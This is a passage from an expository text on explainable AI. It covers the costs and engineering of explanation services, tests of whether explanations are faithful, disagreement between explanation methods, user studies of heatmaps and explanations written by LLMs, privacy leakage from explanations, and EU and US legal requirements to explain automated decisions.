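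The gain in faithfulness is harder to judge. On ImageNet, replacing the regions that the saliency map ranked lowest changed ResNet-18's output only about a hundredth as much as before. But the method trains networks to ignore changes to low-ranked pixels, so it should do well on a test that changes low-ranked regions. The maps also explain a different network, so they do not show what the original, ordinarily trained network was doing.

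### Comparing lost accuracy with the computing bill

An organisation choosing between a readable model and a post-hoc explanation can compare their costs in money. Suppose, with invented figures, that a payment company makes a million decisions, each error costs it $20, and a readable model is one percentage point less accurate than a deep network.

cost of lost accuracy = 1,000,000 × 0.01 × $20 = $200,000

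If the company keeps the deep network and explains every decision, and each explanation takes 10 seconds on a graphics processor that costs $2 an hour, it pays

cost of explanations = 1,000,000 × (10 / 3,600) × $2 ≈ $5,600

The lost accuracy costs about 36 times as much as the computation. The two costs would be equal if the readable model made 278 extra errors per million decisions, a gap of less than 0.03 percentage points, which few tests are precise enough to detect. Even at 72 seconds per explanation, the earlier estimate for LIME on a large language model with fast hardware, the computation would cost $40,000 at the same hourly price.

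The choice between an interpretable model and a black-box model depends mainly on the accuracy gap between them, which many organisations have never measured. If there is no gap, as Rudin reports for the FICO data, the interpretable model is the better choice because its explanations are free. Rudin suggests requiring organisations that introduce a black-box model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

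The measurement of accuracy also has to reflect real use. Rudin describes a network for X-rays that had learned to recognise the word "portable", which some machines print on the image. Such a network can do very well on test images from the same hospitals but lose its advantage when a hospital buys new equipment.

The $20 covers only the errors that the company pays for. If a wrongly blocked customer bears most of the harm, the company's calculation leaves that harm out. A similar calculation for rearrest predictions would have to put a price on wrongly detaining a person, and few people would accept one.

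The payment company also has to approve or block a card within a fraction of a second, so a 10-second explanation would arrive too late for the customer at the till. The readable model could produce reasons immediately, but the company rejects it because of the $200,000. A customer whose card it blocks therefore gets no immediate explanation, even though the computation would have cost about half a cent.

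## The engineering work of adding and checking explanations

Explaining the blocked card costs half a cent only if the company already has a working explanation service. Research code usually runs on one computer, with full access to the neural network and no users waiting for a result. A bank or hospital has to connect that code to a model in daily use, choose its settings, keep it running through every update and check whether the explanations are right. Engineers do most of this work, and their time costs far more than the computation.

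### Connecting the method to a running model

Gradient methods often fail at the first step because engineers commonly convert a trained network to a prediction-only format before deploying it. The conversion merges layers, removes what a backward pass would need and may round each weight and activation to one of 256 values. Rounding makes the output change in steps, so a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect and the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

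Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI*, a guide to Google's explanation service, lists rounding among the operations that rule out Integrated Gradients. For models that contain these operations, it recommends sampled Shapley values, which take more computation. For a loan model with 30 features, Integrated Gradients takes as much computation as 100 forward passes at the suggested starting point of 50 steps. Shapley sampling takes about 775 forward passes, 31 for each of the suggested 25 feature orders.

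The engineers could instead keep the original network alongside the converted one and use the original only for explanations. The two networks' scores will sometimes differ slightly. If the converted network gives a scan 0.301, the original gives it 0.299, and the threshold is 0.300, the radiologist receives an explanation from a network that would not have flagged the scan.

The original network also needs memory for its activations, which took 13 gigabytes for the 80-layer language model and a 10,000-token document. Engineers can reduce this to about 3 gigabytes by saving the activations of every tenth layer and recomputing the others ten layers at a time. But the recomputation adds almost a whole forward pass, so an input gradient takes about as much compute as three forward passes instead of two.

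A customer who uses the model through a supplier's interface can do none of this, and third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems in the latest survey of British financial firms. Methods that alter the input still work, but one LIME explanation needs 1,000 calls, which take two minutes if the supplier allows 500 a minute. Some services return a decision but no score. Hiding one item on an application rarely turns a rejection into an approval, so most calls would return the same decision and reveal nothing about that item.

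### Time limits and bills

Cloud companies sell explanation services that do part of this work, and their documentation shows where customers run into limits. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers SageMaker Clarify, which uses Kernel SHAP. According to AWS's *Synthetic dataset*, the number of model predictions per explanation is the number of samples times the number of baseline records (reference examples), as is usual for this method.

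In 2022, AWS announced in *Amazon SageMaker Clarify now can provide near real-time explanations for ML predictions* that a new feature had cut the wait for explanations from minutes to "seconds or less". The wait depends on the model and the settings, and AWS's *Troubleshooting guide* describes an error that occurs when a request exceeds a 60-second limit. A model that takes 10 milliseconds per prediction, without batching, can make 6,000 predictions in that time. If each sample requires a prediction for each of 100 baseline records, that is enough for only 60 samples, compared with 2,000 in the earlier examples.

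Google charges the same hourly rate for explanations as for predictions. However, Google Cloud's *Agent Platform pricing* warns that explanations take longer, so a service that adds machines automatically may start more of them, which raises the bill. The increase can be large even if few people ask for explanations. For example, a machine that needs 10 milliseconds per prediction can handle 100 requests a second. If one request in 100 is for an explanation that takes a full second, the same traffic needs two machines.

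### Choosing the settings

Someone also has to choose the baseline, the number of samples and, for images, how to divide them into regions. Google Cloud's *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI* warns that attributions "could change dramatically" when the user increases the number of steps or feature orders, and that a different baseline may also change them significantly.

The choice of baseline can change whether a feature appears to help or hurt an applicant. Suppose a loan model adds one point for every £1,000 of income, and an applicant earns £30,000. Compared with a baseline of zero, income contributed 30 points. Compared with an average income of £40,000, it contributed −10. Both numbers are correct, but the lender's letter would tell the applicant that income had helped if the lender used the zero baseline, and hurt if it used the average.

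Google's default baseline for images is all black, so Integrated Gradients always gives a black pixel a score of zero. A collapsed lung leaves air in the chest, which looks dark on an X-ray, so the default would tend to hide the area that matters most to the radiologist. Google suggests adding a white baseline, which doubles the computation.

Google's other method for images, XRAI, divides the picture into small regions and adds up the pixel scores in each. The heatmap is easier to read, but Google advises against using it on X-rays because they have too little contrast. An engineer who knows the software but is unfamiliar with X-rays could easily choose the wrong method.

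### Logs, updates and discontinued software

If a customer complains six months later, the bank needs to reproduce the explanation. To do that, it has to log the input, the model's version, the explanation method and its settings, the software version and the seed for any random sampling. The settings have to be logged for each explanation because they can vary even when the model doesn't. Google's service lets each request override the baseline and the number of steps. Storing 30 scores for each of a million daily transactions takes only about 120 megabytes a day. It is harder to keep every old model in working order, with the software it ran on.

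After each update, the engineers have to confirm that the method still runs, reconsider the baseline if the customers have changed, and repeat the tests. Monitoring adds another task. AWS's *Create a SHAP Baseline for Models in Production* describes a separate job that computes reference attributions from validation data so that the software can compare later attributions with them.

The explanation software can also disappear. Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees complained about unmaintained libraries, and large companies have since cut back their own tools. Google Cloud stopped adding features to Vertex Explainable AI on 16 March 2026 and will shut it down a year later. It refers customers to the open-source versions of SHAP and LIME. Customers will have to rewrite every program that requests explanations, because explanations use a different type of request from predictions. The edition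 of AWS's *SHAP Baselines for Explainability* for its Chinese regions states that Clarify no longer accepts new customers and that AWS plans no new features.

Neither company gave a reason in its notice. Demand may have been weak, or the companies may have decided that free libraries were good enough or that tools built for tables and image classifiers no longer suited what customers were buying. An organisation that chose a managed service to save engineering work now has to do some of that work.

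### Testing without a correct answer

Engineers can test a classifier by comparing its answers with known labels, but explanations have no such labels because nobody knows which pixels a deep network actually relied on. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) note in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that true feature importances are typically unavailable where people use post-hoc explanations.

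For some simple models, engineers can check an explanation method against exact values. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, wrote their own version of Kernel SHAP and ran it on a linear model, whose exact Shapley values follow from a formula. Its results matched the exact values almost perfectly. This check is a good way to find programming errors, but it does not establish that Shapley values answer the user's question. For deep networks, engineers have to use indirect tests.

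If an explanation is faithful, deleting the features it ranks highest should change the model's output more than deleting random ones. Balfaqih and Arief tested this on six models that predict whether medical supplies travel by air or by surface transport. Deleting SHAP's top five features changed the predicted probability by 18.3 percentage points on average, compared with 16.3 points for LIME's top five and 4.7 for five random features.

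The test needs only extra forward passes, but it creates unrealistic inputs, which the model may handle differently from real ones. Of the 47 features, 43 were yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the shipment was going to Nigeria. Replacing an indicator with its average gives a value between yes and no, as if the shipment were going partly to Nigeria. The researchers repeated the test with values drawn at random from real shipments and got similar results, although these inputs could still list two destination countries for one shipment.

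Retraining the network on the data with features removed, as Mundhenk and colleagues did, reduces this problem but requires an explanation for every training example. At one second each, explaining 750,000 X-rays takes almost nine days. Comparing four methods at five levels of removal means training 20 networks. Krishna and colleagues point out that people often use post-hoc explanations on models they have no access to, which rules out this test.

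In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output backwards. This erases what the network has learned, so its saliency maps should change. The maps from gradients and Grad-CAM did change. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative gradients on the way back, produced almost the same maps as before, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using a trained model.

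The signs of the Integrated Gradients scores became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the researchers randomised the top layers, but a person could still make out the photographed bird in the map. The method multiplies gradients by pixel values, so the shape of the input stays visible whatever the weights are. Somebody who judged the map by eye could easily have accepted it as a valid explanation even after the network had been randomised.

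This test takes little work because it requires no training. A companion test takes more, since the engineer has to train a second network on shuffled labels. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), most methods produced maps of a handwritten zero that looked much the same for that network as for a properly trained one.

The result of a sanity check also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed these modified tests. A failure may therefore come partly from the choice of task, and a pass shows only that the map depends on the model, not that it describes the model correctly.

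**Repeating the run.** An engineer can also retrain the model with a different random starting point and see whether the explanations stay the same. Balfaqih and Arief did this 20 times and compared the sets of top five features:

overlap = features in both sets / features in either set

Two sets that share four features have an overlap of 4/6, or 0.67. The average overlap was 0.80 for gradient boosting but 0.38 for one of the small neural networks, which corresponds to fewer than three shared features. A bank that published the main reasons behind such a network's decisions might have to change the published reasons after a routine update, even if its customers and the network's accuracy had stayed the same.

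The researchers say that measuring stability takes little computation, which was true for their small models. But each explained shipment took 10,000 model evaluations, and the study needed 120 million in total. If each evaluation took 10 milliseconds, the study would take about two weeks without batching.

### When explanations disagree

Because there is no correct explanation to check against, many practitioners compare several methods and hope they agree. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

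The interviewees cared most about the top few features, so the researchers measured

feature agreement = |top k of A ∩ top k of B| / k

Suppose one method ranks a loan applicant's income first, debts second and age third, while another ranks debts first, income second and postcode third. Both lists include income and debts, two of the three features, so the agreement is 0.67. A stricter measure, rank agreement, counts only features in the same position in both lists, so here it is zero.

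The researchers compared six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients. On a neural network that sorted news sentences by topic, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely when they scored the same regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels, had almost no rank correlation (0.001).

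More computation would probably not have helped, because the researchers ran the sampling-based methods with enough samples for the results to settle, or with many more than earlier work recommended. Some of the agreement they found is also less impressive than it looks. One dataset had only seven features, so two methods that each picked five at random would share 71% of their picks on average.

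About 25 people looked at pairs of explanations for the same prediction and said which they would rely on. In 86% of their answers about how they resolved disagreements, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do. They chose Kernel SHAP in two thirds of the disagreements in which it appeared, but this preference does not make it more faithful.

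Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong. In Balfaqih and Arief's study, SHAP usually gave the quantity in one shipment to Nigeria a positive score, while LIME gave it a negative one. SHAP compared the quantity with that of other shipments, whereas LIME estimated the effect of a slight increase. A logistics manager who saw both charts could draw opposite conclusions from them.

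Different models also produce different explanations. Balfaqih and Arief's six models had average accuracies within four percentage points of each other, but the average overlap between their top five features was only 0.44. The deletion test suggested that the explanations identified features each model used, so the models themselves probably worked differently, which is another example of the Rashomon effect. An accurate explanation of the chosen model may therefore be a poor guide to which factors matter in the world.

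*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, with a setting that controls how strongly training favors agreement. This makes explanations somewhat less confusing for users, but two methods can agree and both be misleading. The approach also requires retraining the model.

### The 2026 audit of Shapley values

Even the term "Shapley value" covers several methods, because v(S) depends on what replaces the hidden features. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues compared eight variants and asked people to judge them. Most of the researchers work at Feedzai, which makes fraud-detection software.

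The 37 participants, only five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets, including real card payments. For each case they saw the model's score and usually an explanation, decided whether the case was risky, and rated their confidence and the explanation's clarity. The table also shows each variant's result on an insertion test, which restores features in order of importance and measures how quickly the model's certainty recovers.

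| Variant | What replaces a hidden feature | Insertion score (higher is better) | Odds of "clear" | Odds of higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | Zero | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Mean baseline | The feature's average | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Uniform | Any value in a fixed range | 0.76 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Marginal | Values from one real case | 0.75 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Joint-marginal | Each value from a separate real case | 0.75 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
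| Conditional | Values from similar real cases | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Counterfactual | Values from an altered case with a different outcome | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Filtered conditional | Values from cases with scores in a chosen range | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

The odds of "clear" are relative to the average explanation, and the odds of higher confidence are relative to no explanation. If people found the average explanation clear half the time, they would find an explanation with odds of 1.52 clear 60% of the time and one with odds of 0.57 clear 36% of the time.

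Standard tests did not predict which explanations people found useful. The filtered conditional variant had the best insertion score, but participants tended to find it confusing. The zero baseline did best on a deletion test but worst on clarity. The joint-marginal variant was the clearest, although it had one of the lowest insertion scores. Explanations that concentrated credit on a few features were associated with lower confidence, even though researchers often assume they are easier to follow. No variant reliably made decisions more accurate.

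Two design choices weaken the comparison. The screen always showed only the four highest-scoring features, so participants could not see how many other features shared the remaining credit. The researchers also used amortised explainers to make all eight variants equally fast, but the explainers were not equally accurate. For the counterfactual variant, the explainer's top feature matched that of a slow Kernel SHAP calculation only 53% of the time, compared with 90% for the zero baseline. Some of the differences between variants may therefore come from the explainers. The models were logistic regression and gradient boosting, so the results may not apply to deep networks.

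The audit still gives an idea of how much time human judgement takes. At one minute per review, 3,735 reviews would take about 62 hours, and an organisation might have to repeat at least some of them whenever it changed the model or the explanation method.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues left out two other types of variant. One uses a generative model to fill in hidden features with realistic combinations of values, and the other takes into account which features cause which. The researchers considered both incompatible with production risk systems, which need answers within milliseconds. But an amortised explainer could in principle move most of the extra computation into training, as it did for the other eight variants, so speed alone is not a convincing reason to exclude them. The causal variants would also need an expert to specify how the features affect one another, however much computing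 power was available.

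## What explanations gain, what they expose and when the law requires them

An organisation has reason to pay for explanations if they improve people's decisions or if the law requires them. Controlled studies have found mixed effects on decisions. In one factory, heatmaps made workers much better at finding defects, but written explanations from language models have mostly made people agree with the model more often, even when it was wrong.

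### What people learn from a heatmap

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether heatmaps help people predict what an image classifier will do. They asked 64 people with technical backgrounds whether the network VGG-16 would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar training images and the network's answers for them. Half also saw LRP heatmaps for those 12 images. All participants earned £0.50 per correct answer.

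The heatmaps raised the share of correct predictions from 55.1% to 60.7%, which is less than one extra photograph out of 14. The network reported the animal in ten of the photographs, correctly in six and wrongly in four, so a person who always predicted that it would report the animal would have scored 71%. Participants did not know how often it reported the animal, and they tended to assume that it would be right. With or without heatmaps, they predicted fewer than half of its mistakes.

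The heatmaps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. The researchers also asked people which features the network relied on. With heatmaps, 83.9% of the features they named were things a heatmap can highlight, such as ears or legs, compared with 54.6% without. People who saw heatmaps mentioned the background and colours less often. A heatmap cannot highlight the brightness or contrast of a whole picture, so it may draw attention away from a property that matters. It also does not show how far the score would fall if the next horse's legs were out of view.

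### Whether decisions improve

Most people who use a model want to make a good decision, and predicting the model is only a means to that. If a is the share of cases the model gets right, an explanation changes the accuracy of a person's yes-or-no decisions by

gain = a × (increase in correct advice followed) + (1 − a) × (increase in wrong advice overruled)

An explanation that only makes people trust the model more increases the first term and reduces the second, but the total can still be positive if the model is usually right.

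Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) measured both terms in experiments with professionals, reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*. In one experiment, workers at a Siemens factory each checked 200 images of electronic products for defects. In the other, 113 American radiologists each checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Everyone saw a score from an AI system, and a randomly chosen group in each experiment also saw a heatmap. Balanced accuracy is the average of a person's accuracy on items with a defect or lesion and their accuracy on items without one.

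| Measure | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Correct advice followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong advice overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The factory workers improved in both respects and took no longer, at about five seconds per image. Nearly three quarters of those with heatmaps did better than the AI alone, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%. This is the strongest evidence here that an explanation can be worth providing, because the heatmaps added no working time and the task copied the workers' real job.

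The radiologists' improvement is harder to interpret because those with heatmaps overruled fewer of the AI's mistakes. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the formula still gives a gain of about 6.4 percentage points (0.8 × 9.7 − 0.2 × 6.9). Both groups found 90.4% of the scans with lesions, so the benefit came from fewer false alarms. The averages imply that radiologists correctly cleared about 77% of the healthy scans with heatmaps and 68% without.

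Radiologists who saw only the score did worse than the AI alone (82.2%) because they rejected so much of its correct advice. Anything that made them trust the AI more might have helped, even a meaningless heatmap, but the experiment did not test one. In an earlier experiment described by Alqaraawi and colleagues, highlighting words in a review made people trust a model's predictions more, even when the software picked the words at random.

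Other medical studies found smaller effects. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy of 79.9% with an AI's predictions and 82.7% when explanations were added. Explanations improved the results of 34 dermatologists and worsened those of 20. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% with a SmoothGrad heatmap added, but the gain from the heatmap was too small to distinguish from chance. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias.

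### When people bother to check

A person who receives an explanation still has to decide whether to read it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat this as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. In simplified form, checking is worthwhile if

q × V > C

where q is the chance that the AI is wrong, V is the value of catching the mistake and C is the effort of checking.

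Five experiments tested the idea with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was wrong about one time in five. Its explanation was a highlighted path, which passed through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. The experiments measured overreliance, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance. In the largest mazes, which had 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance because following the path took much less effort than solving the maze. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were no better than no explanation, since people had to trace them through the maze themselves. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, but only 15 people saw that version.

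As the formula predicts, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them $0.50 than when it earned $0.01. With a one-in-five chance of an error, checking is worth about 10 cents in the first case and 0.2 cents in the second. At the studies' usual pay of $4 for 20 minutes, people earn those amounts in 30 seconds and 0.6 seconds.

These results help explain why heatmaps were so useful in the factory. A worker could compare the highlighted part of a product with a picture of a faultless one and see at once whether the AI was right. A loan officer who reads that age contributed 55% to a score has no similar way to check whether the applicant will repay. In the mazes, too, the explanation always exposed the AI's mistakes, which no attribution method is certain to do for a deep network.

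### Explanations in words

Language models can produce fluent reasons for almost any prediction. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether such reasons help. They asked 320 people to judge whether students had passed a course or adults earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right about 67% to 76% of the time. Three quarters also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

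No style of explanation made a clear difference to accuracy. People followed the AI more often with neutral explanations than with predictions alone, and much of the increase came from cases in which the AI was wrong. Extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down. The researchers registered their main hypotheses in advance, but they separated right from wrong predictions only in a later, exploratory analysis. The participants were not experts, and GPT-4o is now an old model, though newer models produced similar texts from the same prompts.

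A field experiment found much the same among people screening ideas for improving health. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports on 228 evaluators who made 3,002 decisions about 48 proposals. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 of the evaluators were experts and the rest were community volunteers. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendations and some also saw its reasons. Both groups that saw AI recommendations made better decisions than people working alone, but seeing the reasons did not improve the decisions further.

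*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports a less favourable result from a later version of the paper. Recommendations improved decisions only when they came without reasons. Evaluators who saw reasons were especially likely to follow advice to reject a proposal, so they turned down more ideas that an independent expert panel would have kept. In the formula above, this means that giving reasons reduced the amount of wrong advice that people overruled.

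A written reason for rejecting a proposal is persuasive but hard to check, because the evaluator has to read the proposal to verify it, and the AI was supposed to save them that work. The written directions in the mazes had the same problem.

Explanations can also help people decide when to leave a task to the AI. In two experiments in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, domain experts made predictions and could delegate any of them to an AI. Those who first received a global explanation of the AI's logic became better at judging their own ability and delegated more often and more effectively. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that different tasks need different kinds of support, and advises judging that support by people's performance as well as their confidence and trust.

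### Whether customers want explanations

*Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* predicts that buyers will usually choose a cheaper or more capable model over an explained one. It argues that people can absorb only so much information, so explanations have to stay short and will leave out more as models grow. A company can also profit from a model before anybody knows how to explain it. Because most uses of AI have low stakes, the paper expects few customers to pay extra or wait for an explanation.

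A larger model does not always need a longer explanation. A model with 70 billion weights is 1,400 times the size of ResNet, but a statement such as "you would have got the loan with £2,000 more income" is just as short for either model and can be just as true. It describes one aspect of the model's behaviour, so it does not need to summarise the weights.

The prediction about customers was not based on data, and later evidence only partly supports it. In the survey of banking leaders described earlier, 63% said they would accept a black-box model for better results. However, people in Vasconcelos and colleagues' fifth experiment gave up some of their pay for the AI's help, and gave up more when its explanations were easier to understand or the maze was harder. Neither study observed a company choosing between two real products at different prices. The buyer is also rarely the person who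 most needs the explanation. For example, a bank chooses its credit model, but the model's decisions affect the applicant.

*Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) shows that people may avoid an explanation because of what it could reveal. Participants played loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans from a private American lender, with access to an AI that predicted the risk of default. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% chose to see the AI's risk rating, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when offered one.

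Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI* reports that some participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50, while others received $1.00 if the borrower repaid. Those whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to look at the rating but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. The difference in avoidance almost disappeared when Chan replaced the demographic information with arbitrary details, so a dislike of extra reading cannot account for it.

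The participants had a financial reason to avoid seeing explanations. When an explanation showed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers, people more often overrode the recommendation that would have made the most money. The size of the effect may be quite different in a bank, because the stakes in the study were tiny and professional loan officers have to consider their careers and compliance departments. But a bank that pays its staff by loan performance gives them a similar incentive.

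People can also undervalue explanations when fairness plays no part. In Chan's second experiment, an AI rated a loan as high risk, possibly because the borrower had a two-year employment gap. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent the gap earning a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because participants now knew that the rating was too harsh if the AI was penalising the gap. Instead, the average offer fell by 25.6%. It rose by 23.7% only when Chan guided participants through the reasoning.

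Low demand is therefore poor evidence that explanations have little value. Customers may well prefer the cheaper model, as the paper on model complexity predicts, and make worse decisions because of it.

### What an explanation gives away

An organisation that has an explanation may still prefer to keep it private. Some of the people Bhatt and colleagues interviewed feared that outsiders could use explanations to reconstruct a model or its training data, and simple arithmetic shows that this fear is reasonable.

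Suppose a lender uses a linear scorecard with 30 weights and a constant b. A competitor who sees only scores needs those of 31 suitably different applicants to solve for the weights and b. With a single gradient, the competitor can read off all 30 weights and needs only one score to find b.

A counterfactual can reveal nearly as much. If the program looks for the smallest change measured in a straight line, the shortest route to the approval threshold is at right angles to it, so

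x′ − x = k × w

for some number k. The changes to the 30 features are then in the same proportions as the 30 weights. As x′ also lies on the threshold, the competitor can reproduce every approval and refusal from one counterfactual. Explanations that change only one or two features reveal much less.

A gradient of a deep network describes the model only near one applicant, so copying the network takes many more explanations. But each explanation still provides 30 numbers, while a score provides one, and a competitor can train an imitation to match both the scores and the gradients. Limiting the number of requests slows the copying, but it also makes it harder for auditors and journalists to investigate the model.

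Explanations can also leak information about the people in the training data. Influence methods do this most directly, because their output is a list of training records. If the car insurer in the earlier example had shown customers its records of similar drivers, it would have been showing them other people's accidents. Gradients can leak more subtly. For a linear model whose output is a probability p, the gradient for feature i is

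∂p/∂xᵢ = p × (1 − p) × wᵢ

The factor p × (1 − p) is 0.21 when p is 0.70 and 0.0099 when p is 0.99, so the gradient is about 21 times smaller in the second case. A small gradient indicates a confident model, even if the service hides the probability. Networks are often more confident about records they were trained on, so an outsider can use the size of the gradient to guess whether a person was in the training data. The guess is uncertain for any one person, but if all the training records came from patients at a cancer clinic, a correct guess would reveal a diagnosis.

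Users may also learn how to get a better result without deserving it. If a payment company explained that it blocked a card because the purchase was over £500 at an unfamiliar shop, a thief who learned this could make two purchases of £250 instead. Loan explanations are less of a problem when acting on them makes the applicant a safer borrower, as repaying debts does. But an applicant who learns that the model counts recent credit applications can wait a month and get a better score with no change in the risk to the lender.

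Finally, an explanation can be evidence in a dispute. If a lender stored one of the explanations in Chan's experiment, showing a penalty for female borrowers, a rejected applicant could use it in court. Without the explanation, the same unfairness would be harder to prove. This gives organisations a motive to call explanations too expensive even when the computing bill is small.

### What European law requires

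When the law requires an explanation, an organisation must provide one even if it would gain too little to do so voluntarily. In the European Union, Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. Companies that violate this right can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

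The 2022 paper on model complexity called the European right to an explanation weak and underspecified, which was reasonable at the time. The EU Court of Justice made the right more definite on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court ruled that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data in the credit check.

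Under the ruling, the explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough. The Court suggested that a company could instead tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is essentially a counterfactual. Because of the word "actually", a language model's plausible account of a refusal would not satisfy the ruling if the credit model had used other grounds.

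A company can produce a simple version of this explanation with very little computation. Suppose the lender wants to find the lowest income, out of 64 possible values, at which it would have approved an applicant. If a higher income never lowers the score, a program can repeatedly test the middle value and discard half the range, which takes six forward passes. Ten such features take 60 passes, compared with 5,000 forward-equivalents for the full search in the earlier example. The program would miss cases in which only a combination of changes leads to approval.

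*Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) studied explanations of targeted advertising and loan decisions and found that counterfactuals were unpopular with users, despite their popularity among academics. A lender that gives counterfactuals could add a short list of the main factors in plain words, based on the model's weights or on Shapley values.

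The Court also held that trade secrets do not automatically override the customer's right to an explanation. A company that considers the information too sensitive to disclose must give it to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that the GDPR right does not, because it also applies when a person makes the final decision based on an AI system's output. It covers significant decisions in most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring. People who believe such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act's credit-scoring category excludes fraud detection, so Article 86 would not help the customer with the blocked card.

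Article 86 does not prescribe an explanation method. A bank might describe what the model does, how much weight the loan officer gave its score and which factors counted most in this case. The description of the model is a global explanation that the bank can write once. Identifying the main factors requires a local explanation, and describing how the officer weighed the score requires a record of what the officer did.

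The start date of Article 86 has become less certain. It was originally 2 August 2026, but the EU's Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the duties for the listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties, so lawyers can argue about whether its date moved too. A cautious bank would prepare as if the article already applied, while a rejected applicant can rely on it with more confidence from December 2027.

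### What American lenders have to say

In the United States, lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before deep learning. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require them to tell the applicant either the specific main reasons or that the applicant can ask for them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. The official commentary on the rule advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

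The commentary describes two acceptable ways to select the reasons from a scoring system. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results.

The two comparisons can lead to letters that give different main reasons. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 10 for debts. If people just above the pass mark average 35 and 18, the shortfalls are 15 and 8, so income is the main reason. If all applicants average 25 and 22, the shortfalls are 5 and 12, so debts are the main reason. This is the baseline problem from the previous section, but here the official commentary accepts both baselines.

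For a scorecard, these calculations are simple subtraction. For boosted trees or a neural network, a lender can compute Shapley values with one of the same two groups as reference examples, then convert the most negative values into standard phrases. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, was already popular among the firms in the British survey. The lender only has to name the factors in the letter, so the letter reveals far less about the model than a gradient does, but it also gives the applicant less information about what to change.

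The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, said in circulars in 2022 and 2023 that lenders cannot use a model's complexity as an excuse for not giving specific reasons, or pick an inaccurate reason from a sample form. The agency can easily withdraw circulars, and it cancelled 67 guidance documents at once in May 2025. But the Act and Regulation B themselves require specific reasons, so lenders must give them whether or not the circulars remain in force.

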